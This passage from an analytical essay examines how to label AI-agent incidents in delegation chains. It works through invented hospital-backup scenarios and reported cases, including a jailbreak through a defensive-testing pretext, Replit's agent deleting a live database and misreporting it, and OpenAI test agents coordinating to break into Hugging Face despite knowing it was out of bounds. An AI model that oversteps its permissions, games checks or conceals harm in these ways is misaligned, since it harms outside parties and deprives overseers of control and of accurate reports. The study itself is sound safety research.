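The logs would fill most of the table's columns for instructions, information and actions, and the details about tools would fill the authority column. Public databases have almost none of this because they depend on news stories and voluntary submissions. Developers hold the prompts and logs, which can contain personal data or trade secrets. They have little incentive to publish what they find, and their liability if they do is legally uncertain. In 2025, organisations had no secure channel for sharing such material with each other.

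The evidence may also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. A law requiring companies to report would only partly help. *Lessons for Editors* points out that a device may never have logged the relevant input, or that somebody may have destroyed the log.

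Longer chains make this worse. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and that agents' memory systems may be inadequate for tracing what happened. The text an orchestrator passes to a sub-agent is often what a coder most wants to read, but it may be held by a company that no reporter contacted.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline tests and ran current models on them. They found that reports seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Their five test models failed to reproduce 51 of the reported claims, and 11 of those claims depended on a product detail missing from the report.

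Reporters often fill such gaps by quoting the agent. But in the same tests, agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and those built on GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. These were simulations, and the rates in real products may differ, but an agent's apology or denial is still too weak as evidence to fill a cell in the table.

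A coder should mark information as missing when the report doesn't give it. Kumar and colleagues use explicit missing values for whatever a source doesn't establish. They left the field for tool privileges out of their analysis because too few sources covered it, so even a registry built around agents has too little data on authority to analyse. Atherton and McGregor discourage routine "Unknown" tags, which clutter searches, but without such tags an empty field can mean either that the information is unknown or that nobody looked for it. Goals, Methods, and Failures, a classification scheme that the AI Incident Database hosts, marks each judgement as "known" or "potential" and keeps the passage of text behind it, so a later reader can see which cells came from a source and which the coder inferred.

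### What the record format leaves out

Editorial rules keep some information out of records, even when reporters had it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave speculative motives and their own interpretation of intent out of an incident's description, because the database's policy is to record allegations without ruling on them. An editor who writes that somebody meant to cause harm is making a finding about a real person, usually from a few newspaper articles.

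But intent separates misuse from the other three areas, and the guide's own "misuse" lens also depends on it. If the shop's owner had secretly wanted to shame her customer in front of his manager, a careful editor might write the same 500 characters as for the innocent version. Under the rule, an editor can still report intent that a court has established. Coders can also find hints of intent in other fields, since the deployer of a system can be listed as "scammers" or "attackers". That works for a fraud with one obvious culprit. In a delegation chain, the deployer field can list whoever selected, operated, authorised or used the system, in no particular order, so a coder may learn that an attacker was involved without learning which link the attacker controlled.

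Atherton and McGregor give five questions for deciding which harms enter the database. The first is whether there is a specific event, meaning a discrete occurrence or a traceable series of them. The other four are whether an AI system is identifiable, whether it is causally implicated, whether there is harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. A trend or a general criticism doesn't qualify. If a source reports only a statistical disparity or an aggregate risk, editors should treat it as an issue until somebody can identify the underlying incidents.

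Requiring an event is sensible because without one, an editor can't date the record, check whether the database already has it or say who was harmed, and the collection would soon fill with forecasts and opinion pieces. But the harms this leaves out are mainly structural. For example, a gradual handover of political responsibilities to AI systems has no date or first victim. Most such harms will never be recorded as incidents for coders to classify, so a small number of "structural" labels in the database is weak evidence that structural harm is rare.

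Harm that unfolds slowly can still qualify under the rule. The Dutch scandal lasted for years but qualifies because identifiable families received identifiable decisions. Editors have also been more inclusive in the past. According to *Lessons for Editors*, they chose to include harms to society at large in the database, such as YouTube allegedly recommending election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The paper described such incidents as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

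### When the headline names the wrong cause

A new season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* was due to premiere on 22 November 2026, but the finished edit disappeared five weeks before that date and the premiere moved to 2027. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server and that the agent had deleted everything. TechRadar repeated the claim in *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, but also asked whether an agent was definitely responsible and, if so, what anyone had told it to do. The news desk of TV4, which had commissioned the show, also picked up the claim, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

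TV4's programme director then denied it, and the channel's inquiry blamed "the human factor", not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* includes that finding in its text, but its headline still attributes the deletion to the agent. A coder who trusted the headline would list Mastiff, the agent and the deletion in the chain, then weigh "mistake" against "misalignment". If TV4 is right, the agent doesn't belong in the chain and the event isn't an AI incident.

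Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, and they count this case as one of two that their sources contradicted. But TV4's account also has weaknesses. The channel has kept the details of its inquiry private, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* noted that the programme director did not rule out AI entirely. "The human factor" could even describe an employee who gave an agent too much access.

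Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to let an unchecked headline define where an incident begins and ends. If later reporting casts doubt on AI's role, they tell editors to pause or revise the record, and editors may have to remove it from the incident collection if nothing supports that role any longer. Until TV4 or Mastiff publishes more, a coder should mark the agent's link in this case as disputed and assign no label.

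## One constructed case with one fact changed at a time

Real incident reports leave out so much that two coders may disagree only because they guessed at different facts. An invented case can include every fact the coders need, and changing one fact at a time shows which ones a label depends on.

In this invented case, a company stores backups for a hospital. Some hold the only copies of old patient scans, which a retention rule requires the hospital to keep for ten years. A manager at the company asks its orchestrator to cut the cloud bill by Friday. The orchestrator delegates the storage work to another vendor's storage agent, which has permission to list, move and delete files. The storage agent deletes the hospital's backups, and nobody can restore them.

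**manager → orchestrator → storage agent → deletion → hospital**

### Nobody told the agents about the rule

In the simplest variant, the manager doesn't mention the retention rule and nothing the agents read contains it. The best label is mistake, because the storage agent "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences". The deletion also took only seconds, and the manager intended no harm.

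There is a reasonable argument for misalignment too. If the folder bore the hospital's name, a capable model could probably predict that patient records fall under some retention rule, which would make the reason for the harm intrinsic. Shah and colleagues also say that developers can train models to check with the user before important, irreversible actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, gives deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task. If the vendor had trained its agent to ask first and the agent went ahead without asking, the vendor would disapprove of whatever in the model caused that.

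The classification depends on what the agent could see and how the model interprets it. If the files had only numbers for names, misalignment is hard to defend. If the hospital's name was visible, classifying the incident requires running the same model on the same folder to test whether it identifies the files as records to keep. If the model identifies them and deletes them anyway, it has an intrinsic reason for the harm, but if it can't identify them, it lacks a capability, which Shah and colleagues treat as a source of mistakes.

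The structural label, which a coder might also consider, doesn't fit this deletion, because one more sentence from the manager would have prevented it. Tomašev and colleagues do offer a good explanation of why such deletions could recur. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, they argue, this range includes any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain without any agent questioning it.

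### The orchestrator's summary dropped the rule

Now suppose the manager writes "keep anything under a retention rule", and the orchestrator leaves this out of its summary for the storage agent. Experiments suggest such losses can be common. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites a measurement by Li and Wang on financial governance tasks, in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% when a single agent did the whole job to 85% when an orchestrator passed work to a sub-agent.

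*The Missing Boundary* (2026) contains two runs that differ only in whether a summary kept the constraints. In both, an agent had to repair a live service after a failed update, and the summary had replaced its earlier context. When the summary omitted an instruction to wait for the person in charge of releases, the agent switched the service back to an older version without permission. The same model reported the problem and asked what to do when the summary included the instruction.

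These runs support the label "mistake" for the storage agent, which would probably have kept the backups if it had received the rule. The label also matches what Shah and colleagues wrote about systems that work on nested subproblems without the constraints on the whole task. The argument for misalignment concerns the orchestrator, which had the rule. If the orchestrator regularly drops constraints from its summaries, the model has a tendency that its developer wouldn't endorse.

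A rule can also survive a handoff but lose its binding force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewer model tasks with a clear obstacle, such as a missing approval. They checked that the reviewer had spotted the obstacle, then varied how the finding reached a second model that chose the action. When the finding arrived in full, the second model never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the obstacle, the obstacle lost its binding force in 76.7% of cases and the second model chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened more handoffs (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%).

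The tasks were synthetic, and the second model's default policy was to proceed if it saw only a caveat, so these rates are a poor guide to how often real products fail. But they show that a coder needs the exact text of the summary. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses "constraint drift" for a rule that is still present somewhere but no longer governs the action that matters. If the orchestrator had written "a retention rule may apply, to be confirmed later", the storage agent would have had the information. A coder who chose "mistake" would then have to argue that the agent could not recognise the rule as binding.

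### The storage agent read the rule and deleted anyway

In this variant, the storage agent receives the rule intact but deletes the backups because its vendor trained it to maximise savings. Misalignment is the obvious label, since the system "knowingly causes harm" and the intrinsic reason is a training reward that included savings but did not include compliance with retention rules.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with rules they had to follow. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in its database qualified. The agent decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' lab results were probably data entry errors, and overwrote them. Across twelve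 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0% to 62.8%, as judged by a panel of other models that read the full record of each run.

Suppose the storage agent's log also contains an excuse, for example that the rule covered original scans but not backups. A coder might then prefer "mistake". But Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly, so a sincere belief can still count as misalignment if training produced it. The useful test is to run the agent on the same files without a savings target. If it reads the rule correctly, the target probably caused the misreading. If it still misreads the rule, "mistake" is easier to defend.

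Li and colleagues also had models judge their own earlier runs, and the models often called their behaviour unethical. This shows that a model can recognise the violation, which matters for a definition based on what a system could in principle predict. It is weaker evidence that the model recognised the violation while acting.

The label also requires harm "against the intent of the developer", and the storage agent's developer is the vendor. If the vendor chose the reward carelessly but never wanted anyone to lose medical records, the label applies. If the vendor knew that its agent would override retention rules and sold it anyway, the deletion was not clearly against its intent. It wouldn't be misuse by the manager either, since he wanted no harm. Only the vendor's internal documents are likely to show which is true.

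### An outsider planted a false note

Someone with a grudge against the hospital leaves a text file beside the backups. It states that the retention period ended last month. The storage agent reads the file and deletes the backups.

Misuse is the best label if the codebook counts outsiders as users, because a human "deliberately uses the AI system to cause harm". Otherwise the best label is mistake, since the agent didn't know the note was false and the manager meant no harm. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about defending agents from planted instructions, assumes that the attacker is usually a third party rather than the user.

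A coder could also argue for misalignment if the agent detected the trick and complied anyway. A broader argument for misalignment rests on the agent's general readiness to trust what it reads. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a "confused deputy", an agent with certain permissions that accepts a request from an agent without them, as if somebody had authorised it. The report adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. If this readiness to trust counts as an intrinsic reason, nearly every successful planted instruction becomes misalignment, which seems too broad.

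Who wrote the note also matters, because agents can write false records. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of room for their earlier history. A small share contained permissions or requirements that contradicted the record.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in which OpenAI's o3, one of several agents organising an event, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 told another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. If the note about the hospital's backups had a similar origin, no human intended the harm, and misuse would no longer be a plausible label.

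### The manager hid what he wanted

Suppose the scans are evidence in a complaint against the manager's friend. The manager wants them gone and expects that a demand for large savings will get rid of them. He sends the orchestrator the same message the honest manager sent.

His message contains no harmful instruction, so the deletion fits only the longer definition of misuse, where "uses" covers exploiting what agents will predictably do. The agents know no more than they did in the simplest variant, so a coder who looks only at them will choose "mistake". But harm that the user intended can't be coded as "mistake", so the correct label is misuse.

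A coder can't tell this manager from an honest one by reading the agents' logs, and the wording of the request may not help much either. Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, one with a direct order to make sure of the result and one that only stated what depended on it. Grok-4.20 committed violations in 69.2% of runs with the direct order and 56.4% with the softer wording, while GPT-5.5 did so in 17.5% and 25%. None of these requests represented a malicious user. An impatient manager with an unrealistic target could therefore cause the same deletion as a dishonest one.

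The deciding evidence lies outside the chain, for example in the manager's private messages or in records of whether he checked which files would go. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that a user's intent becomes very hard to establish when agents take on further agents, because his instructions are further removed from the result. This makes misuse harder to prove but doesn't change what the manager wanted, and most coders would probably agree on the label if they could read his messages.

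### The manager ignored a warning

This manager means well. An engineer has warned him that the storage agent sometimes deletes too much and that a person should approve each deletion. He gives the agent full deletion rights with no approval step because Friday is close.

Coders will probably choose "mistake", since the agent did not know about the rule and nobody wanted the harm. That label leaves out the manager's recklessness. A coder could argue for misuse because the manager "intentionally uses" a system he knows to be dangerous, but the definition also requires that he use it in order to cause harm. If the engineer had warned that the agent would certainly delete the hospital's files, it would be harder for the manager to claim that he didn't intend the loss.

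Tomašev and colleagues want agents to require explicit confirmation before irreversible actions. For long chains they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the person for new authority. By that standard, the storage agent's design was also at fault, because it let the manager leave out the approval step.

The structural label fits poorly, since an approval step would apparently have prevented the harm. That step might have failed if reviewers faced hundreds of requests a day and started to approve them by reflex, a problem that Reid and colleagues discuss at length. The company's records might show how often its reviewers reject a request. But even if they approve everything, better safety controls in the storage agent could have prevented the deletion, and the definition of structural risk excludes harm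 that one system's controls would have prevented.

### Two agents deleted two copies

In the last variant, the hospital has its own copy of the scans, and the retention rule requires only that one copy survives. The hospital's agent has instructions to free up space by deleting files the company also holds. The storage agent has instructions to delete backups of files the customer also holds. At noon, each agent checks the other organisation's inventory and finds a copy. The hospital's agent deletes its copy at 12:01, and the storage agent deletes the other at 12:02.

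Many coders would call this structural, because the harm arises from "multi-agent dynamics" and both agents followed reasonable instructions. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions with no decisive step, and say it can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

The case, however, fails both of DeepMind's tests for structural risk if they are read literally. Two minutes is too short for anyone to counteract the problem, and a single change would have prevented the harm, because the scans would still exist if either agent had kept its copy. The structural label is defensible only if the coder considers only changes that one party could reasonably have made with what it knew.

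A coder could instead record two mistakes, since each agent lacked one fact about the other. The objection is that the hospital's deletion did no harm by itself, and the storage agent's deletion did harm only because the hospital had already deleted its copy. How quickly the inventories updated could help decide. If they updated at once, the storage agent could have checked again at 12:02 and found that the hospital's copy was gone, which favours "mistake". If they updated only overnight, a second check would have shown the same outdated entry, which strengthens the structural argument.

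### Pooled or separate knowledge

When the orchestrator drops the rule from its summary, two coders can read the same complete log and still classify the incident differently. A coder who pools what the two agents knew will choose "misalignment", and a coder who considers each agent's knowledge separately will probably choose "mistake".

Criminal law has the same problem with companies. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes two approaches. Under the identification doctrine, a company's knowledge is that of the people who direct it. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, courts can combine what different employees knew. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, the second doctrine arose in the United States because managers could avoid liability by dividing their staff so that no employee had full knowledge of an illegal act. The leading case is *United States v. Bank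 of New England* (1987).

Critics quoted in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* object that the doctrine can punish a company's negligence as if it were knowledge. According to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), only some courts accept pooled knowledge, and courts have generally rejected attempts to establish intent in the same way. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis complains that the debate has overlooked social epistemology, the formal study of what groups know.

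Both sides of the legal argument about pooling knowledge apply to agents. Without pooling, a developer could avoid the misalignment label by splitting a system into parts that each know too little. But if knowledge is pooled, a system that loses one sentence counts as causing harm knowingly. Shah and colleagues support pooling when they count all the information contained in a system as something it knows. However, they class errors on nested subproblems as mistakes, which supports treating each part's knowledge separately.

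For most chains, the better reading is to judge each agent by what it knows, not by what all the agents know together. The passage on subproblems is the closest the paper comes to describing delegation, and pooling the agents' knowledge would leave few incidents classed as mistakes in any chain where some agent had the missing fact. An orchestrator that withholds the rule to get the files deleted is still a case of misalignment when knowledge is kept separate, because it knows both the rule and the likely result.

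### One agent or the whole chain

Pooling makes sense only if the chain is a single system. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) discusses the philosopher Peter French's argument that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. An orchestrator and sub-agents that one developer built to work together have a similar structure. The company's orchestrator and another vendor's storage agent have less of that structure, and the hospital's agent and the storage agent share no decision rules.

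Agents may share little information even in a well-organised chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes orchestrators that have nominal authority but see little of a sub-agent's reasoning, and sub-agents that control the action but lack the wider context. This limited view is a reason to assess each agent separately. But in the two-copies variant, a coder who does so could find nothing wrong with either agent and miss the interaction that caused the harm.

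### Whose intent counts, and which failure to label

Coding the variants with a dishonest manager and a careless vendor requires deciding whose intent counts. The manager's hidden motive makes the deletion misuse only if he, and not the orchestrator, counts as the storage agent's user. The vendor's attitude matters only if, under the codebook, the relevant wishes are the vendor's and not those of the orchestrator's developer. Logs may not identify the person behind an action, for example because several people share one service account, but identifying that person doesn't settle whether their intent counts.

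Coders also have to choose between the first failure and the last. When the orchestrator drops the rule, the summary is the first failure and the deletion is the last. Sun and colleagues tested a repair at each point on a set of defective handoffs. Restoring the full description of the obstacle cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0%. Telling the second model to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs remained defective. Because both repairs worked, coders can't decide which failure to label by asking what would have prevented the harm.

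*VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for finding the agents responsible for a failure, leaves out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed. Under that rule, one coder could name only the orchestrator here, while another could include the storage agent because its deletion contributed. In the case of the dishonest manager, a coder who starts from the first failure would choose misuse, and one who looks only at the last would choose mistake.

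### Missing evidence and undecided definitions

Coders can tell why they disagree by imagining that they have every log and private message and can rerun every agent. If they would then agree, they were missing evidence. Otherwise, the definition leaves the case undecided and only a rule can settle it. That rule could be part of a definition, such as who counts as a user, or a tie-break for when two labels fit.

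*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a typical example of missing evidence, in which a log records one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent started the task. A coder with a log like that would see the storage agent's deletion but could not tell most of the seven variants apart. All seven might appear in a database as "an AI agent deleted hospital backups during a cost-cutting exercise".

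Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish three reasons attribution can fail: the record is incomplete, the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record, or there is no decisive step. They regard the first two as problems that better record-keeping can address. That seems too optimistic about complete records. Two coders can find both the orchestrator's omission and the storage agent's deletion in a complete log and still disagree about which was decisive, because nobody has defined "decisive".

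Several variants need evidence first and a rule afterwards:

| Variant | Defensible labels | Deciding question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agent was told of the rule | Mistake; misalignment | Would the same model identify these files as records to keep? | Evidence: file names and repeated runs |
| 2. The orchestrator's summary dropped the rule | Mistake; misalignment | Does the orchestrator's knowledge count when the storage agent acts? | A rule, once the coder has the text of the summary |
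| 3. The storage agent read the rule and deleted anyway | Misalignment; mistake if it misread the rule | Does it read the rule correctly without a savings target? | Evidence: repeated runs; also a rule on whose intent counts if the vendor accepted the harm |
| 4. An outsider planted a false note | Misuse; mistake; misalignment if the agent detected the trick | Does an outsider count as a user? | Evidence of who wrote the note, then a rule |
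| 5. The manager hid his wish to destroy the backups | Misuse; mistake if his motive stays hidden | Did he want the backups gone? | Evidence: his messages and conduct |
| 6. The manager ignored a warning | Mistake; misuse if he knew harm was certain | Does accepting a known danger count as intending harm? | A rule, once the coder knows what the warning said |
| 7. Two agents deleted two copies | Structural risk; two mistakes | Could either agent reasonably have prevented the loss with what it knew? | Evidence of how the inventories worked, then a rule on which changes count |

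## Four reported incidents and the labels each could bear

Reports of real incidents seldom include the facts that would settle how to label the invented ones. The four below range from one user with one agent to hundreds of agents that took harmful instructions from each other. The evidence varies too, since one case rests largely on a company's announcement, while in another, outside investigators read more than a thousand agents' transcripts.

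### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the first case public on 13 November. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators got past Claude's safety features by presenting the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

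**operators → Claude agents → intrusions → about 30 organisations**

Misuse is the right label for the campaign as a whole, because the operators directed the system and wanted to spy on the targets. They also had to lie to get its help, which is good evidence that Anthropic would have objected. The label would hold even if Anthropic identified the wrong group, because a criminal gang with the same aims would also have misused Claude. The figure of 80 to 90% doesn't affect the label either, because it measures the agents' share of the work, which the definition of misuse doesn't limit. The operators chose the purpose, so "independently" doesn't mean that the agents chose their own goals, though a coder might read it that way.

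The agents' part is harder to label. If Claude believed the story, most people would say it was mistaken, but DeepMind's scheme doesn't count a harm that the user intended as a mistake. This isn't a problem for a coder who gives the whole incident one label, though a coder who labels each link separately has no label for a deceived agent.

Misalignment would fit if Claude recognized that the story was false and continued anyway. The incident would then be both misuse and misalignment, the overlap that Filan pointed out and Albanie accepted. A coder could also argue that training had made Claude too ready to believe what people said about themselves, but that argument is too broad for the same reason as with the planted note in the hospital case.

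The list of targets is a better clue, because thirty organisations that include chemical manufacturers and government agencies would be an odd set of clients for one round of defensive testing. An agent that saw the whole list had a reason to doubt the story, but an agent that saw only one network did not. The missing evidence is therefore how much of the campaign each agent could see, and whether any agent's reasoning contains a doubt that it then set aside. Coders can rule out the structural label without that evidence, because the operators could have prevented the harm by not starting.

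Anthropic's full report, which has the same title as the announcement, was written by a team that investigates "real world cases of misuse", so the label was in place before anyone asked what the agents knew. The label is also convenient for Anthropic because it places the bad intent outside the company, whereas "misalignment" would raise questions about how Claude was trained. The law firm Paul Weiss follows Anthropic's account in writing that the attackers "tricked" Claude, and could hardly do otherwise without the prompts. These are reasons to record the agents' part as unknown instead of assuming that the deception worked every time, though they don't show that "misuse" is wrong.

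### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database (the one behind the live site) of a business called SaaStr. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. It happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and Wang and colleagues report that the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent. Kumar and colleagues use the case as their example of an incident with real data loss, in contrast to EchoLeak.

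**user → Replit's agent → deletion → SaaStr**

The chain has only one handoff, so no orchestrator could have dropped the user's instruction from a summary, and a coder doesn't have to decide whether to pool what several agents knew. The incident isn't misuse, because the user forbade the change. It isn't structural either, because the reported cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site, and separate databases would have prevented the loss.

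That leaves misalignment and mistake, and there is a good case for each. The agent had a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to need a change to the database, and credentials for the live system. If its training had taught it to put finishing a task above a user's restriction, the harm had an intrinsic reason that Replit would surely disapprove of, which fits misalignment. But the agent could have known that the change was forbidden without knowing that it would reach live data. It might have expected to alter a test copy, which would have been disobedient but harmless, and the harm would then fit mistake.

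The coder has to decide what the agent must have known. If it knew that it was breaking a rule but not that the databases were shared, DeepMind's short definition of misalignment favours "mistake", because the agent didn't knowingly cause the harm. The longer definition favours "misalignment", because a tendency to override restrictions is still an intrinsic reason.

The missing fact is what the agent had read about where its commands would take effect. If it had read a settings file with the live database's address, that might be enough to show that it knew. Wang and colleagues' later reconstruction of the incident supports the shared database as a cause, but can't show what this agent had read.

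The agent also misreported what it had done. Because this happened after the deletion, it is weak evidence of what the agent knew beforehand, though many coders will treat it as a sign of misalignment. A coder who thinks the false account did further harm should treat it as a separate step with its own label.

Replit had reason to stress the shared database, which it could correct by changing its product, because an agent that ignores repeated instructions is harder to defend to buyers. The customer had reason to stress the disobedience. Both accounts can be true, but the coder still has to choose between the labels they suggest. This choice will come up often, because Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that they studied.

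### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in computer environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet.

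Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

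An outside investigation was published on the same day as the technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

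This isn't a delegation chain of the usual kind, because OpenAI started each agent separately and no orchestrator created the others. Delegation grew up on the message board. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received an assignment that originated with it. The links look like this:

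| Link | Instruction received | Authority held | Known to have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test staff | None; they started the tests | Could run and stop the tests | Some staff had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May |
| Agents that coordinated others | Exploit one target program through the specified flaw | Could work inside the test environment only | That the instructions ruled out other routes to the flag |
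| Agents that joined the attack | A task of the same kind, then requests and assignments from other agents | Could work inside the test environment only | In many cases, that Hugging Face was outside their task |

The staff's row matters because they had several chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the message board.

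### Trying all four labels on the break-in

The evidence is strongest for misalignment, because the record covers both what the agents knew and how OpenAI had trained them. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another explained why it would continue, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to join, and another avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

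OpenAI's review of the training gives the intrinsic reason. Agents had earned rewards after getting round the limits of their environment, and this behaviour became more frequent over time in one training run that contributed to the research model. Coders almost never see such evidence.

The evidence about the agents' reasoning has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues ran automated classifiers over only 10 to 30 transcripts to assess whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the material. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. However, a charitable reader would tend to miss signs that agents knew they were out of bounds, so this bias makes the finding that they did know more credible.

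The label "mistake" seemed more plausible in July than it does now. Before the two reports came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts are compatible with Carreira's remark, but not with the claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking, at least for the many agents that discussed the limits of their task.

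A coder could still object that being out of bounds isn't the same as doing harm, and some agents may have thought that looking at private data would hurt nobody. But others considered the effect on outsiders. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, another vetoed the idea because the email would probably be unwanted. Agents that could see a problem with an unwanted email could presumably also see one with taking private files.

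The agents did make an error, though of another sort. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved through the specified flaw, and within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a different way to work out their flags. They believed that ExploitGym's scorer, the program that marks the answers, would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had. Their false belief was a mistake in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't affect DeepMind's label, which depends on whether the system knew that harm would follow. The activity also went on for days, which is hard to reconcile with "a short sequence of outputs".

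Misuse requires a user who wanted the harm, and no human did. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a use it intended could hardly go against the developer's wishes. That leaves only agents as possible misusers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Whether this was attempted misuse depends on whether agents can be users, which the recorded words of both agents don't settle. If they can, the second agent tried to misuse the first. If only people can be users, the exchange took place inside a misaligned group and involved no misuse.

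The structural label has more support here than in the other cases. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that one long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Removing any one ordinary participant from the 700 would have changed very little.

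But nearly all of those agents were copies of one model. The definition of structural risk excludes harm that a change to a single system would have prevented, and better training of that model would have been such a change. The staff might also have prevented the harm by stopping the tests on 27 June. A coder can apply the structural label only by counting every running copy as a separate system and disregarding what the staff could have done.

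The order of events is another reason to prefer misalignment. On 8 May, four days before any agent left a note for another, an agent in training that couldn't finish its task offline tried to get around the block on internet access. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file tried to use a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials. OpenAI was training several research models at the time, so these agents may not have run on the model that later led the attack. Still, agents acting individually showed a tendency to go outside the task before those using the message board had become a collective. The board explains the scale of the break-in better than it explains why agents were willing to attempt it.

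To settle the matter, someone would have to run the research model alone, on tasks with and without a solution, and see whether it still targeted an outside company. OpenAI has deactivated the model, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's investigation covered neither question. OpenAI has answered the first from its own data, but the outside investigators didn't check its answer.

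### How OpenAI and others described it

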